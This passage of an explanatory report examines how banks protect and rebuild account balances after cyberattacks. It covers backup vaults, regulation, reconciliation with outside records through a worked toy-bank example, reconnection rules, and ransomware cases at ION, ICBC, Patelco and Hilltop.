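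There has been no public report of anyone using a vault in a real emergency. Martin reported in *Thwarting Data Nightmares* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2022) that no institution had yet needed to. The June 2025 deck has a timeline for an activation but no example of one. The wind-down notice thanks contributors for ten years of specifications, guides and discussion but does not mention a rescue. A secret activation seems unlikely, because the bank's customers would have been checking their balances on another organization's system.

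All the evidence that a restoration would work therefore comes from tests. Lawrence reports that the standard requires a full test of the recovery process and recertification every 12 months. Such a test should reveal missing keys and unreadable files, but it is less likely to show how a platform would cope with a million worried customers in one morning, or whether a provider could serve several affected banks at once.

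### A false balance in a sound vault

A file can meet all five requirements even if its balances are false. If someone uses an ordinary-looking entry to move 100 from Ana to Cy before the close, the extract shows Ana with 350, Ben with 450 and Cy with 280. The format is correct, the hash matches, and the monitoring log records a successful night. The vault locks the file and protects Ana's false balance as well as it would have protected the true one.

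A defender of the vault can fairly reply that the bank can compare the extract with its other totals before sealing it. These are the results for the toy bank, whose general ledger shows deposits of 1,080:

| What went wrong | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the file after extraction | The hash no longer matches |
| The extract leaves out Ben | Accounts total 630, not 1,080 |
| A one-sided entry credits Cy with 100 | Accounts total 1,180, not 1,080 |
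| A false transfer moves 100 from Ana to Cy | Accounts total 1,080, as they should |

The false transfer passes here for the same reason that it passes the check at the close.

The vault keeps copies from many nights, so an earlier copy should still hold the true balance if the bank discovers the false entry within the retention period. Neither the white paper nor the deck gives a minimum number of nights to keep copies. Immutability doesn't help after the retention period, because it preserves every contaminated copy until its lock expires and cannot bring back a clean copy that has already expired.

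Old copies could also shorten the detection delay. The change in each balance from one night to the next should equal the net total of that day's entries on the account. Ana opened at 500 and paid Ben 50, so if someone overwrote her stored balance with 350, the comparison would show a drop of 100 that no entry explains. A bank could run this check every night in the vault, out of the intruder's reach, as long as it also copied the day's entries there. The check would not catch the false transfer in the table, because that transfer has a matching entry.

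Dell's vault scans the stored data for evidence of corruption to judge whether a copy is fit for recovery. The white paper gives no detection rates and does not describe what counts as evidence. A scanner would probably detect that a file of account records had been encrypted, but it would probably miss a false balance of 350 in Ana's account, because 350 is an ordinary balance.

Silent corruption also does not activate the vault, because the bank's systems keep running and its continuity plan does not fail. The design seems sensible for Sheltered Harbor's stated mission of preserving confidence when critical systems fail. In a case of silent corruption, the vault holds old balances that the attacker cannot change, but the bank still has to work out which of them are correct.

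### What the law demands

No US law requires a bank to have a Sheltered Harbor vault. The banking agencies' binding security guidelines, issued under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, tell each bank to consider protecting customer information against destruction, loss or damage from technological failures and environmental hazards such as fire and water. In 2020 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC gathered their existing expectations for the largest banks into a paper on operational resilience, without adding new ones.

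US regulators have instead encouraged vaults through guidance. According to the deck, the examiners' 2019 handbook on business continuity and the 2020 statement from the FDIC and OCC refer to Sheltered Harbor. The deck presents these references as recognition of Sheltered Harbor as the industry's standard-setter and certifier. The references are awkward now that the organisation is closing.

Three US documents from August and September 2026 leave the duties much as they were. U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services Sector-Specific Goals* (2026) selects security practices from an existing industry checklist and states that the goals create no new obligations or supervisory expectations. In the same month the OCC and FDIC adopted a final rule that narrows what counts as an "unsafe or unsound practice". The law firm Nutter (2026) explains that a practice must now depart from prudent standards and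 also be likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances or a material loss to the insurance fund, or have already caused such harm. The rule is not about backups, but a bank with poor backups has usually lost nothing yet, so an examiner would have to argue that a rare event is likely enough to meet this test.

The third is a joint statement of 11 September on how small banks deal with core providers, which Nutter (2026) also summarises. The agencies acknowledge that because a few large providers dominate, a small bank has limited power to negotiate contracts, get information and monitor its provider. A bank in that position would struggle to find out how its provider separates the vault from the ledger, let alone insist on changes.

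The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies. Article 12 requires them to write a backup policy that sets which data they copy and how often, based on how critical the data is, and to test their backup and restoration procedures periodically. A firm that restores data with its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the source system. Clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers must be able to recover all transactions as they were at the moment of disruption, which is much stricter than recovering them as of the previous day's close.

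The same article also covers whether the restored data is true. After an incident, a firm must carry out checks, including reconciliations, to keep the integrity of its data as high as possible. It must do the same when it reconstructs data from outside parties, so that the records in different systems agree. The law therefore requires some of the checking that a vault does not do, but only once a firm knows it has had an incident. However, Article 12 does not require the backup copy to be offline or immutable, so a bank could comply with a less protected copy than Sheltered Harbor would accept.

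Hong Kong is closer to the American approach. In 2021 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, asked them to assess whether they needed a "secure tertiary data backup". This is a third copy, besides the live data and the usual backup, that a bank keeps off its network and protects from alteration. The local bankers' association wrote the guidelines. The regulator's request has more force than a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't require every bank to build a third copy.

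British regulators focus on keeping services running rather than on backup copies. Banks must identify their important business services and set the longest tolerable disruption to each. They had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios, and how they do so is largely up to them. To survive silent corruption under these rules, a bank would need a way to find out that its figures were wrong, but the rules do not specify one.

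### The two-hour goal

Financial market infrastructures, such as payment systems and clearing houses, have a much shorter time limit for recovery. Under the CPMI-IOSCO principles of 2012, they should plan to resume critical systems within two hours of a disruption and to complete settlement the same day, even in extreme circumstances. After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies set a similar goal in 2003 for the organisations at the centre of clearing and settlement.

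Two hours is a reasonable recovery target when a building is on fire and the operator only has to switch to the second site. After an integrity attack, the operator first has to find a clean copy, replay the log and check the result.

At the full-replay speeds in most of Ko and colleagues' tests, a system that handles ten million transactions a day could replay about one and a half to two and a half days of transactions in two hours, leaving no time for checks.

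Restarting on false figures can do irreversible damage. Suppose a central bank's payment system comes back after two hours and shows a bank with 100 million more than it has. The bank, or whoever is behind the false entry, pays the money out. Settlement finality then protects those payments, just as it protected Ben's 350. A long stop is also harmful, because banks that are waiting for money cannot make their own payments, and the shortage spreads from bank to bank.

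CPMI-IOSCO addressed this conflict in its 2016 guidance on cyber resilience. Under the guidance, infrastructures should still build and test the ability to resume safely within two hours. In a real disruption, however, they should use judgement so that restarting does not increase the risk to themselves or others, keeping in mind the importance of settling by the end of the day. If a system stops at 11 a.m. and the day ends at 6 p.m., an operator following this advice could spend up to seven hours on checks and recovery instead of two.

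Critics could say, with some reason, that this turns the two-hour rule into an aspiration. A CPMI-IOSCO review in 2022 found that a small number of infrastructures still lacked adequate plans for meeting the two-hour goal after a cyberattack, and treated this as a serious concern. The committees' own 2026 toolkit allows for an outage of several days in the ransomware scenario where only offline copies survive. Copies kept out of an attacker's reach are hard to have ready within two hours because the separation that protects them also slows their return.

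The goal is still useful because it forces operators to prepare decisions and tools that they could not invent during an attack. It would be dangerous only if an operator felt obliged to meet it with unchecked figures, and the wording of the 2016 guidance gives operators good grounds to refuse to do that.

Even a bank or infrastructure that has restored its records cannot resume normal business alone. Its partners may have disconnected to protect themselves, and they will want evidence before they reconnect. The *Reconnection Framework* (2025) from SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, divides this process into five steps: assess, remediate, assure, reconnect and recover. An industry group first published it in 2020 with the endorsement of the US Treasury. The assurance step may involve dozens of business and trading partners, who each need to know that the problem is over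 and will not come back. If the attack changed balances, a clean malware scan will not be enough for them, and they can compare the bank's records with their own records of what they paid it and what it paid them.

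## Rebuilding balances from other institutions' records

Banks reconcile their books with the records of other institutions every working day. After an attack, they can use the same comparisons to rebuild balances they have lost or no longer trust.

### What a bank matches every day

At the end of the day or early the next morning, software tries to match each of the bank's entries with one in files from outside the bank.

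| The bank's own record | The outside record | A typical difference |
|---|---|---|
| Its account at the central bank | The central bank's statement | The bank has posted a payment that has not yet gone through |
| Its accounts at correspondent banks | The correspondents' statements | A correspondent has deducted a fee |
| Customers' card purchases | The card network's clearing file, a list of purchases that the bank has to pay for | The bank has posted a purchase twice |
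| Wages, bills and other batch payments | The clearing house's batch files | The clearing house has rejected a payment with a wrong account number |
| Securities held for customers | The depository's list of positions | The bank has missed a share split |

Reconciliation software pairs the bank's entries with the other institution's by reference number, amount and date. An entry without a match is called a break, and staff have to explain it. Most breaks have ordinary causes. If Ben buys something for 40 on Monday, his bank usually sets the money aside at once, but the card network's file may not arrive until the next day, and the money moves later still. The break disappears when the file comes in. Staff therefore sort breaks by age as well as by amount, because a difference of 40 from yesterday is probably a late file, while one from last month is probably a mistake or something more serious.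 Once they know the cause, they post a correcting entry or ask the other institution to correct its records.

Comparing only closing balances can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the central bank's statement shows that the toy bank received 80 and paid out 40, while the bank's own books show 90 in and 50 out. Both records close at 940, so only a line-by-line comparison reveals that two entries are wrong. The Industry Working Group therefore wants operators to reconcile the transactions as they arrived, the results of processing them, and the positions during and at the end of the day. It also thinks automated matching tools are unrealistic for smaller clients.

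The outside record also has to be independent. After an attack, the bank should get a fresh statement directly from the central bank, because a copy stored on its own network may be as unreliable as its ledger. The Industry Working Group warns that connections between firms can spread corrupted data to institutions that might otherwise have supplied accurate records. If the toy bank sends a depository a false instruction to move shares, the depository's books will match the toy bank's. A partner's record is therefore good evidence of what the partner received and did in response, but weak evidence that the bank's customer wanted the transaction.

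### The order of work after an attack

Guidance for clearing and settlement operators covers most of the steps in a rebuild, and ordinary bank practice supplies the rest. For a bank with a damaged customer ledger, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The bank fixes a cut-off, a moment after which it posts nothing more to the damaged ledger. It lists payments still in progress separately, so that staff do not count them twice.
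2. It restores the last copy that it reconciled, on machines isolated from its network.
3. It collects files for the missing period from the central bank, correspondents, card networks, clearing houses and securities depositories.
4. It replays the missing transactions in order, using its own log if it trusts the log and the outside files if it doesn't.
5. It matches the result against the outside statements, line by line and then by balance.
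6. It puts anything it cannot explain in a suspense account, which holds amounts whose owner or cause is still unknown.
7. It gives provisional credit to customers who seem to be short. They can use this money while the bank investigates, but the bank may take it back.
8. It reopens, at first with a limited range of services.

Choosing the copy in the second step is difficult. CPMI-IOSCO describes the ideal starting point as a "golden point", the state of data and systems before the attacker was present. The last reconciled copy may be later than that, because a copy that contains a false internal transfer still passes reconciliation. If investigators can date the intrusion, the bank should start from a copy made before that date.

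The Industry Working Group recommends that operators and their participants agree on restore points in advance so that they can start reconciling immediately. But it allows that after a ransomware attack, restoring the latest available copy may be better than returning to an agreed point earlier in the day, because the latest copy preserves payments that the system had already completed.

CPMI-IOSCO suggests doing the rebuild in an isolated environment, where one team can look for a clean copy while another works out how the attack happened. It also describes a quicker alternative, "fix-forward", in which staff correct the live data instead of restoring an old copy. This suits cases where the damage is limited or restoring would take too long. The risk is that the operator is running on records it doesn't fully trust.

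The Industry Working Group is most doubtful about the step of collecting outside files. In the worst case it considered, an operator loads an old snapshot and asks its participants to help recreate the business day, which the group calls "not ideal". Participants differ in how well they can resend data, especially data their systems have already processed, and the coordination may not scale to many clients. The group suggests investigating a way for clients to resubmit selected instructions, such as all those for one client or all those between two times. Another idea is for the operator to update positions by loading back in the reports it had already sent to its clients.

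An ordinary bank can probably rebuild its balances from other institutions' records more easily than a clearing house can. The bank needs files from a handful of institutions that already produce them every day, while a clearing house needs them from hundreds of participants of varying competence. CPMI-IOSCO recommends agreeing on data sharing with trusted third parties in advance. Without such agreements, a bank could spend the first day of a crisis seeking permission from a card network's lawyers to get another copy of last week's file.

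The suspense account lets the bank keep rebuilding its records when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the central bank's statement shows that 80 arrived, but the message naming Ana as the payee is lost. The toy bank records the 80 in the suspense account as owed to an unknown customer and asks the sending bank who it was for. Its books balance in the meantime, but Ana can't spend the money.

If a US bank can't finish investigating a consumer's complaint about an electronic transfer within ten business days, it must generally credit the disputed amount provisionally, and can then take up to 45 days in total to finish. A bank that had lost a day of records might have to do this for thousands of customers at once, some of whom would be mistaken or lying.

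According to the Industry Working Group, some operators could resume settlement while they were still reconciling earlier transactions, or even with some data missing, whereas others could not restart until they had restored and reconciled everything. CPMI-IOSCO's conditions for a safe restart include thoroughly checking the restored data and completely removing the cause of the attack. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep readily accessible records of what they do before and during a disruption. For a rebuild, these records should include every item that staff moved into suspense, credited provisionally or decided to ignore, because some of those decisions will turn out to be wrong.

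### One lost day at the toy bank

In this example, the toy bank starts again from its opening figures, and an attacker destroys one day's entries along with the log. The bank still has its reconciled copy from the previous close. On the lost day, Ana received 80 from a customer of another bank, Ben spent 40 by card, Cy took 30 from the bank's own cash machine, and Ana paid Cy 60. The card payment settled the same day, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic short.

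| | Ana | Ben | Cy | Total deposits | At central bank | Cash | Evidence outside the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored copy | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | Reconciled at the last close |
| Ana receives 80 | +80 | | | +80 | +80 | | Central bank's statement, sending bank's message |
| Ben spends 40 | | −40 | | −40 | −40 | | Card network's clearing file |
| Cy withdraws 30 | | | −30 | −30 | | −30 | Machine's own log, count of the notes left |
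| Rebuilt balances | 580 | 260 | 170 | 1,010 | 940 | 70 | |
| Ana pays Cy 60 | −60 | | +60 | | | | None |
| True balances | 520 | 260 | 230 | 1,010 | 940 | 70 | |

The rebuilt ledger passes every check in the procedure. Each outside record has a matching entry, the central bank confirms the 940, the machine contains 70, and deposits equal assets at 1,010. But Ana's balance is 60 too high and Cy's is 60 too low.

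A little algebra shows why more careful matching would not help. Let x be the amount that Ana paid Cy during the day. The outside files settle everything else, so the three balances are:

Ana = 580 − x, Ben = 260, Cy = 170 + x

The balances add up to 1,010 whatever the value of x, the missing internal transfer. The bank's rebuilt figures assume x is 0, but it is actually 60. Matching totals therefore cannot reveal a missing internal transfer, just as it could not reveal the false transfers in the earlier examples. A bank with a million customers has a million unknown balances but only one total, so the total gives it almost no information about how much it owes each customer.

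The share of a bank's payments missing from other institutions' records depends on the bank's size. If people paid one another at random, about 2% of customers' payments would stay inside a bank that held 2% of a country's accounts, and about 40% would stay inside a bank that held 40%. Real payments aren't random, and a small-town bank may have a higher share of internal payments because it holds the accounts of both the main employer and its staff. Still, the largest banks generally have the most internal transfers to reconstruct.

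Balances are also hard to rebuild when one institution holds many people's money in a pooled account and their names are in somebody else's books. The institution's statement can show the total but not each person's share, as customers of the US firm Synapse found after it collapsed in 2024.

### Evidence for internal transfers

The bank therefore needs evidence about individual payments, and the best is usually a copy of the instruction itself. Many banks hold each instruction in a message queue between their app and their core system until the core is ready to process it. If Ana's instruction to pay Cy survives there, with the time, the amount and both account numbers, the bank can replay it like any other entry.

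Queues have weaknesses as evidence. Many delete a message soon after the core system processes it, so the message the bank needs may be gone within minutes. An instruction also doesn't prove that the payment went through, because the core may have rejected it for lack of funds. The same message can arrive twice, and a replay that doesn't check for duplicates would pay Cy 120. An intruder with access to the bank's network may also have been able to reach the queue.

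A separate recorder would solve most of these problems. CPMI-IOSCO recommends capturing transactions and positions almost as they happen and storing them in an isolated environment, partly to help identify false entries. For operators with a second, technically different facility, it suggests that participants send their data to each site separately and that one-way devices keep an intruder from reaching the second site through the first. A bank could do the same for its app by recording each instruction in the vault before the core system receives it, so the 60 would survive the attack. The Industry Working Group considers logs of business events useful alongside other tools but not sufficient on their own. That seems right for a bank too, because a log of instructions leaves out the interest and fees that the core system calculates.

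Server logs from the app help show who gave an instruction. They may record that someone logged in to Ana's account from her usual phone and approved the payment with a code. This is decent evidence that Ana made the payment, but someone who had her phone or stole her login would leave much the same trace. Screenshots from customers are much weaker evidence because they are easy to fake.

Branch records are reliable evidence for the few payments that still go through a branch. Someone attacking over the network cannot alter a signed paper slip, and a teller's list of the day's transactions should match the cash in the till.

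Company customers may be the most underrated source of records. A firm that pays 500 staff has a payroll file listing each name, account and amount, and its accountants reconcile its double-entry books for the firm's own purposes. If the employer and all its staff bank at the toy bank, one file could replace 500 missing entries. A restored copy of the bank's records should also still contain the instructions for rent and other standing orders due on the lost day. The bank could post these payments and treat them as provisional until someone objects.

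An account statement that the bank sent Ana before the attack is good evidence of her opening balance, particularly if she has it on paper or in her own email. But the bank produces statements from its own ledger, so one printed after a false entry repeats the error. Even that statement shows what the ledger contained when it was printed, which can help to establish when a balance changed.

Complaints can take months to arrive, and they come mostly from customers who lost money. Cy will probably notice that 60 is missing, but Ana has a reason not to report her extra 60. US rules generally give consumers 60 days from the statement to report a wrong electronic transfer, and EU rules give payers up to 13 months from the payment, so a bank can't assume after a week without complaints that its rebuilt balances are right. Some people would also claim payments that never happened, especially if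 news of the lost records got out.

The bank can still get good evidence by asking the other party. If Cy reports that Ana paid him 60 and Ana agrees, the bank has a statement that costs her 60, which few people would make falsely. Until she replies, the toy bank could credit Cy provisionally:

| | Ana | Ben | Cy | Total deposits | Central bank and cash | Suspense account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
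| Rebuilt | 580 | 260 | 170 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 0 |
| Provisional credit to Cy | 580 | 260 | 230 | 1,070 | 1,010 | 60 |
| Ana confirms | 520 | 260 | 230 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 0 |

The 60 in the suspense account is a claim on someone the bank has not yet identified. If Ana has already spent all 580, she ends up overdrawn by 60 and the bank may lose the money. A temporary limit on withdrawals would reduce that risk, but it would annoy customers whose balances are correct.

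### Payments that nobody can undo

A bank can repair a false internal transfer with a correcting entry, subject to its contracts and the rights of the customers involved. Once the money has gone to another institution, settlement finality applies.

Finality protects everyone who later receives the money. Suppose the toy bank pays 100 to Bank B, and Bank B uses the money to pay Bank C. If the toy bank could cancel its payment an hour later, Bank B might be unable to cover its payment to Bank C, and Bank C would have to work out which of its own payments had depended on that money. Banks would have to wait a long and uncertain time before they could safely rely on a payment. A payment through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, is final when the Fed credits the receiving bank's account. In the EU, the Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 protects payment orders that have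 entered a designated system, even if the sender then becomes insolvent.

This limits how the operators of these systems can make repairs. The Industry Working Group notes that not every operator could correct or reverse transactions, particularly where doing so would put finality in question. Restoring an old copy raises the same problem, as the toy bank's rollback to 11:59 showed.

A payment made on a forged instruction still happened, so the true record has to include it. If someone had also forged an instruction on the toy bank's lost day and sent 200 from Ana's account to another bank, the central bank's statement would show 740 instead of 940. With its 70 in cash, the bank would have 810.

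If the toy bank leaves the forged payment out because Ana never agreed to it, its true deposits of 1,010 exceed its assets by 200, and every future reconciliation with the central bank will show the same break. The correct treatment has two parts. The bank records the payment of 200, and it records that the loss isn't Ana's:

| | Ana | All deposits | Central bank and cash | Claim for the stolen 200 |
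|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forged payment | 520 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 0 |
| Payment recorded against Ana | 320 | 810 | 810 | 0 |
| Bank refunds Ana | 520 | 1,010 | 810 | 200 |

The bank then tries to recover the 200 separately. It can ask the receiving bank to freeze and return the money, go to court or claim on insurance. Any money that comes back arrives as a new payment in the opposite direction, and the original stays in both banks' books. If nothing comes back, the bank writes off the claim and its owners bear the loss. Whether Ana gets her refund depends on the law and on how careful she was, but the central bank's statement is the same either way.

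A rebuilt ledger should show what really happened, including the forged payments, rather than the accounts as they would have been without the attack. The bank then needs to work out who should bear the cost.

### Less time to check

Daily reconciliation developed alongside payments slow enough for staff to check the records before the money left. Suppose someone adds a false credit of 100 to Cy's account at seven on a Friday evening. If the money can leave only in a batch file on Monday morning, staff have the weekend to find the false credit and hold the payment. With an instant payment, the 100 could be at another bank before anyone checks the records. EU rules require euro-area banks to deliver instant payments within ten seconds, at any hour of any day.

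A bank can reconcile every hour instead of once a day. CPMI-IOSCO describes a more advanced arrangement in which systems send each other records of events as they happen, so that reconciliation is continuous. Even this is too slow to catch a payment that takes ten seconds, so its main benefit is preventing false payments after the first.

The bank can also delay or refuse unusual payments, but these checks look for suspicious behaviour and can stop honest customers' payments too. Faster matching doesn't help with Ana's 60, because there is still no outside record to match.

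Round-the-clock payments also complicate the cut-off, because some may be in progress at any moment. The bank can disconnect from the instant system, and other banks' payments should then fail at once and leave the money with the senders. But a payment sent in the last second before the disconnection may be complete in one bank's books and missing from the other's. Staff have to find each such payment by hand or by matching records.

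Instant payments make part of the rebuild easier. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment system, settles each payment individually, so the central bank has a separate record of each one. When banks settle only the net difference, a bank rebuilding its accounts also needs the clearing house's file to identify the individual payments.

### Getting reconnected

The partners that cut a bank off during an attack may have had reasons other than malware. SIFMA points out that sending more transactions to a compromised firm can complicate reconciliation and leave both sides unsure of their positions. In the toy example, the bank has to find and replay every payment that arrives after the attack.

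A partner may disconnect only partly, by agreeing to stop sending payments for a while but leaving the connection in place, or by blocking the bank's access to a shared system. SIFMA expects security staff to make any urgent decision to disconnect, while the business side usually decides when to reconnect. Each firm decides for itself, so a bank could be reconnected to one card network days before another.

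SIFMA's framework calls for a signed attestation that the bank has removed the attacker and tested its systems, including its backups. The signer is either a senior person responsible for security or operations, or an outside firm the bank has hired to investigate. A full forensic report usually takes longer, and SIFMA advises partners to consider deciding whether to reconnect before they receive it. This is sensible given the time pressure, but partners may then reconnect on the bank's own assurance before anyone has finished establishing what the attacker changed.

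A bank checks its balances while reconnecting to other institutions. The bank and selected partners reconcile corrupt transactions and look for mismatches among completed, pending and existing ones. They then exchange small test payments, ideally first in a test system and then out of hours in the real one. Reconciliation matters more than these tests, because a successful payment shows that the link works and both sides post new entries properly, but not that their starting balances were correct.

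The G7 Cyber Expert Group advises the finance ministries and central banks of seven large economies. Its *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* follows the same five steps, draws on the SIFMA document and sets no regulatory expectations. It adds that partners should have a chance to challenge the attestation, and that a bank may declare itself ready for a "degraded but safe state of operations". Under such a declaration, a bank that has rebuilt its records of outside payments but is still working through internal transfers could resume paying other banks in modest amounts while keeping limits on withdrawals.

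Some clearing houses have binding rules. In March 2025 DTC, the main US securities depository, and two affiliated clearing houses filed proposals to rewrite their rules on disconnecting participants, and the SEC, the US securities regulator, later approved an amended version. PolicyRisk's *SEC Greenlights Fixes for Wall Street System Glitches and Outages* (2025) summarises the result. A participant must report a disruption in writing immediately, and within two hours at the latest. Before a disconnected participant can return, it must provide:

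- a detailed report, or a summary of one, from an outside cybersecurity firm, covering the timeline, the root cause and the repair of serious problems;
- confirmation that its systems have run normally for at least 72 hours;
- an attestation from one of its officers;
- an indemnity that the clearing house accepts.

It also has to show in a test environment that it can resend earlier messages, reverse or cancel submissions and confirm that messages are intact. These abilities help a bank rebuild a lost day, since resending instructions without being able to cancel duplicates could make its records worse. At least two of the clearing houses' most senior managers then have to approve the reconnection.

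The 72-hour condition sets a minimum length for the outage. A bank whose systems come back on Monday morning can't meet it before Thursday morning, however good its vault and however quick its replay. Before the SEC approved the rules, critics also objected that they covered all kinds of operational failure, so a clearing house might disconnect a firm with an ordinary outage and spread the disruption. Caution is easier to justify when balances are in doubt, because if a clearing house accepts false instructions from one participant, others bear the consequences.

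A disconnected bank still owes money for transactions it made before the attack. CPMI-IOSCO advises clearing houses to have another way to tell such a participant what it owes and collect payment, so that a solvent firm does not default merely because it is offline. Other temporary measures include longer operating hours, instructions by secure email or telephone, and partly manual processing of the most urgent payments. All of these create records outside the normal systems, and the bank must enter them in its ledger and reconcile them once it reconnects.

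## Cases in which bank systems or records were destroyed or encrypted

In early 2023, ransomware hit a software supplier used by many brokers around the world, who then had to record their futures trades manually for about a week. This attack is the best documented of those in which financial firms lost records or had to shut down the systems that held them. Most other victims have disclosed how long the disruption lasted but little about which copies of their records they used to recover.

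### The futures market without its software

ION Cleared Derivatives is a division of ION Markets, a Dublin company that sells trade-processing software to banks and brokers. Many of its customers are clearing members, firms that deal with a futures clearing house on behalf of clients. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, and the clearing house stands between buyer and seller to protect each if the other defaults. After an exchange matches a trade, software like ION's assigns it to the right client and helps the clearing member work out what that client owes.

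ION's service stopped in the early hours of 31 January 2023, London time. *The Hack That Upended Derivatives Trading Spurs Calls for Action* (Insurance Journal, 2023) links the attack to LockBit, a Russian ransomware gang, and reports that it affected 42 ION clients. These included fewer than 20% of the clearing members of CME, the largest US futures exchange group. *Ion cyber outage continues as banks rely on workarounds*, in the trade publication Risk.net, named ABN Amro, Macquarie and RBC among the affected clients.

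Staff at these firms did the software's work by hand. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Sends World of Derivatives Trading Back to the 1980s* (2023) reported that traders and brokers kept track of deals in spreadsheets and that some firms typed individual trades into exchanges' websites. Macquarie said it had finished processing the trades for each day of the outage. Other firms fell behind. According to the minutes of a hearing at the CFTC, the US futures regulator, the attack halted deal matching and delayed reconciliation.

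Manual processing was possible because the trades had taken place on other institutions' systems. The exchange had a record of each trade and the clearing house had a record of what each member held, so a broker with no working books of its own could still get both records.

Those records are less useful for working out what each client holds, because a US clearing house typically keeps the futures of a member's clients in one pooled account. If two funds bought 50 contracts each and a clerk enters 60 for one and 40 for the other, the total still matches the clearing house's, just as the toy bank's total still matched despite the missing internal transfer. The clerk's error should be found much sooner, though, because professional funds keep their own lists of trades and check them daily.

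On 5 February, ION told clients that it had restored 80–90% of the servers and data for its futures service, as Risk.net reported in *Ion*. Two firms were already back online, and a source told Risk.net that ION was replaying earlier days' trades to bring them up to date. Four trading days had passed since the attack, so ION had far less to replay than the toy bank in the 75-day example. Even so, Risk.net expected that synchronising the data with clearing houses could take days. One likely difficulty was that a trade a broker had typed in by hand during the outage could appear a second time in the replay.

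The wider industry began reconnecting on Monday 6 February, according to *FIA's CEO Walt Lukken speaks on cyber resilience before CFTC* (2023). The FIA, the futures industry's trade association, circulated SIFMA's reconnection guidance to its members. About 150 people joined its first conference call on the day of the attack, and by the end of the week it was inviting more than 700. Lukken credits exchanges and clearing houses with extending deadlines, keeping clearing windows open and giving firms more time to recover data. As head of the trade association, he has reason to praise its members, but the extended deadlines probably did help, since a firm working from spreadsheets needs longer to establish what it owes. The day after reconnection began, two metals traders were still seeing delays matching deals on the London Metal Exchange, according to Kitco's *ION brings clients back online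 after ransomware attack* (2023).

The regulator's statistics took much longer to recover. Each week the CFTC publishes a report on how many contracts different kinds of traders hold, compiled from data that firms submit. On 2 February the CFTC said that some firms lacked the information to prepare their daily reports on large traders. The agency's notices, reproduced in CSI's *CFTC Commitments of Traders Delays* (2023), show that the weekly reports due on 3 and 10 February each came out exactly three weeks late.

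Even then, the CFTC's staff replaced the number of outstanding contracts in five markets with their "best estimate". Three of the markets were for electricity, one was for palm oil and one was for US interest rates. The estimates show that the firms' records still didn't fully agree after three weeks of work. They are market totals in a statistical report, though, so they don't show that any client's holding remained in doubt.

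### A USB stick for the Treasury market

On 8 November 2023, ICBC Financial Services discovered a ransomware attack and disconnected its affected systems. The firm is the New York brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. It clears and settles trades in US government bonds, known as Treasuries, and in repos, which are short-term loans made by selling a security and agreeing to buy it back.

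BNY Mellon, the bank that settles most Treasury trades, could then no longer receive ICBC's instructions in the usual way. ICBC's staff reportedly put the settlement details on a USB stick and sent it across Manhattan by messenger. The firm said it had cleared the Treasury trades of 8 November and the repos of the following day. But unsettled trades reportedly left it temporarily owing BNY Mellon about $9 billion, and its parent in China had to put in capital to cover the debt.

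BNY Mellon's ledger showed every bond and dollar that had already moved. Trades that two firms had agreed on but not yet settled were harder to reconstruct, because only ICBC, its clients and their trading partners had the details. The other side of each trade could in principle have supplied a copy, but collecting copies from hundreds of firms takes time, and Treasury trades normally settle the next business day.

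The USB stick could have carried malicious software as well as wrong figures, because it came from a firm that intruders had just broken into. BNY Mellon reportedly wanted an outside security firm to vouch for ICBC's systems before reconnecting them, much as SIFMA's framework recommends.

Recovery depended on money as well as records. ICBC could lend its New York arm billions of dollars while staff sorted out the trades. An independent broker in the same position might have failed within a day or two, however good its backups.

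### Two weeks at Patelco

Ransomware disabled the main systems of Patelco Credit Union, a California cooperative that lends to households and is owned by its depositors. Patelco had $9.7 billion in assets and 502,421 members when the attack struck on 29 June 2024, according to CU Times (2024). Members lost the mobile app and electronic transfers, and some could not access their money, according to KQED's *Patelco Restores Most Banking Services Weeks After Massive Ransomware Attack*.

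Online and mobile banking came back on 15 July, sixteen days after the attack. Patelco's chief executive said it had restored most functions and the most-used services but still had progress to make. If Patelco had restored service on Sheltered Harbor's one-day timetable, members would have had access to their balances and some cash about two weeks earlier.

Patelco's public updates dealt with services and did not explain how it rebuilt the accounts. It said it would remove most fees for July and August and reimburse members for late-payment charges from other companies. This was generous and also a practical way to repair the records. An outage makes many fees wrong because members can't move money to avoid them. To find each wrong fee, Patelco would have had to work out what every member would have done with a functioning account, but it could remove most fees with a single rule. The same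 approach would have dealt with Ana's fee of 10 for a refused rent payment without any tracing.

### Hilltop National Bank

Hilltop, a Wyoming bank with about $1.1 billion in assets, took its systems offline on 9 September 2026. One customer had been unable to use online banking since the night of 7 September, and the bank announced "interruptions" the next morning. McFarland (2026) reported in *Customers Shocked As ‘Cybersecurity Incident’ Shuts Down Hilltop Bank Across Wyoming* that the bank did not recognise a cybersecurity incident until just after midnight on the 9th. It then disconnected everything from the internet, including its backup system, to keep the problem from reaching the backups.

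Unplugging the backups was sensible, but it came at least a day after the first signs of trouble. If malicious software was the cause, the backups from the nights of the 7th and 8th might be contaminated.

Hilltop National Bank has not said whether anyone encrypted, deleted or stole its data, or whether it received a ransom demand (Topping, 2026, *Hilltop National Bank closes Wyoming branches after cybersecurity incident*). It may not have lost any records. The head of a local cybersecurity non-profit speculated that the attacker might have been an AI, but she had no inside knowledge and said it "could have been anything".

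Debit cards kept working, with a combined limit of $1,000 a day on purchases and cash withdrawals. Hilltop has not explained how. Banks usually do this through stand-in processing, in which the card network or a processor approves transactions for a bank it cannot reach, up to limits the bank has set. If the processor had no current balances, the daily limit was Hilltop's main protection against overdrafts, like the toy bank's limit of 100 on withdrawals from a restored copy. The protection was fairly loose, since a customer with $1,500 in the account could in theory have spent $7,000 in a week.

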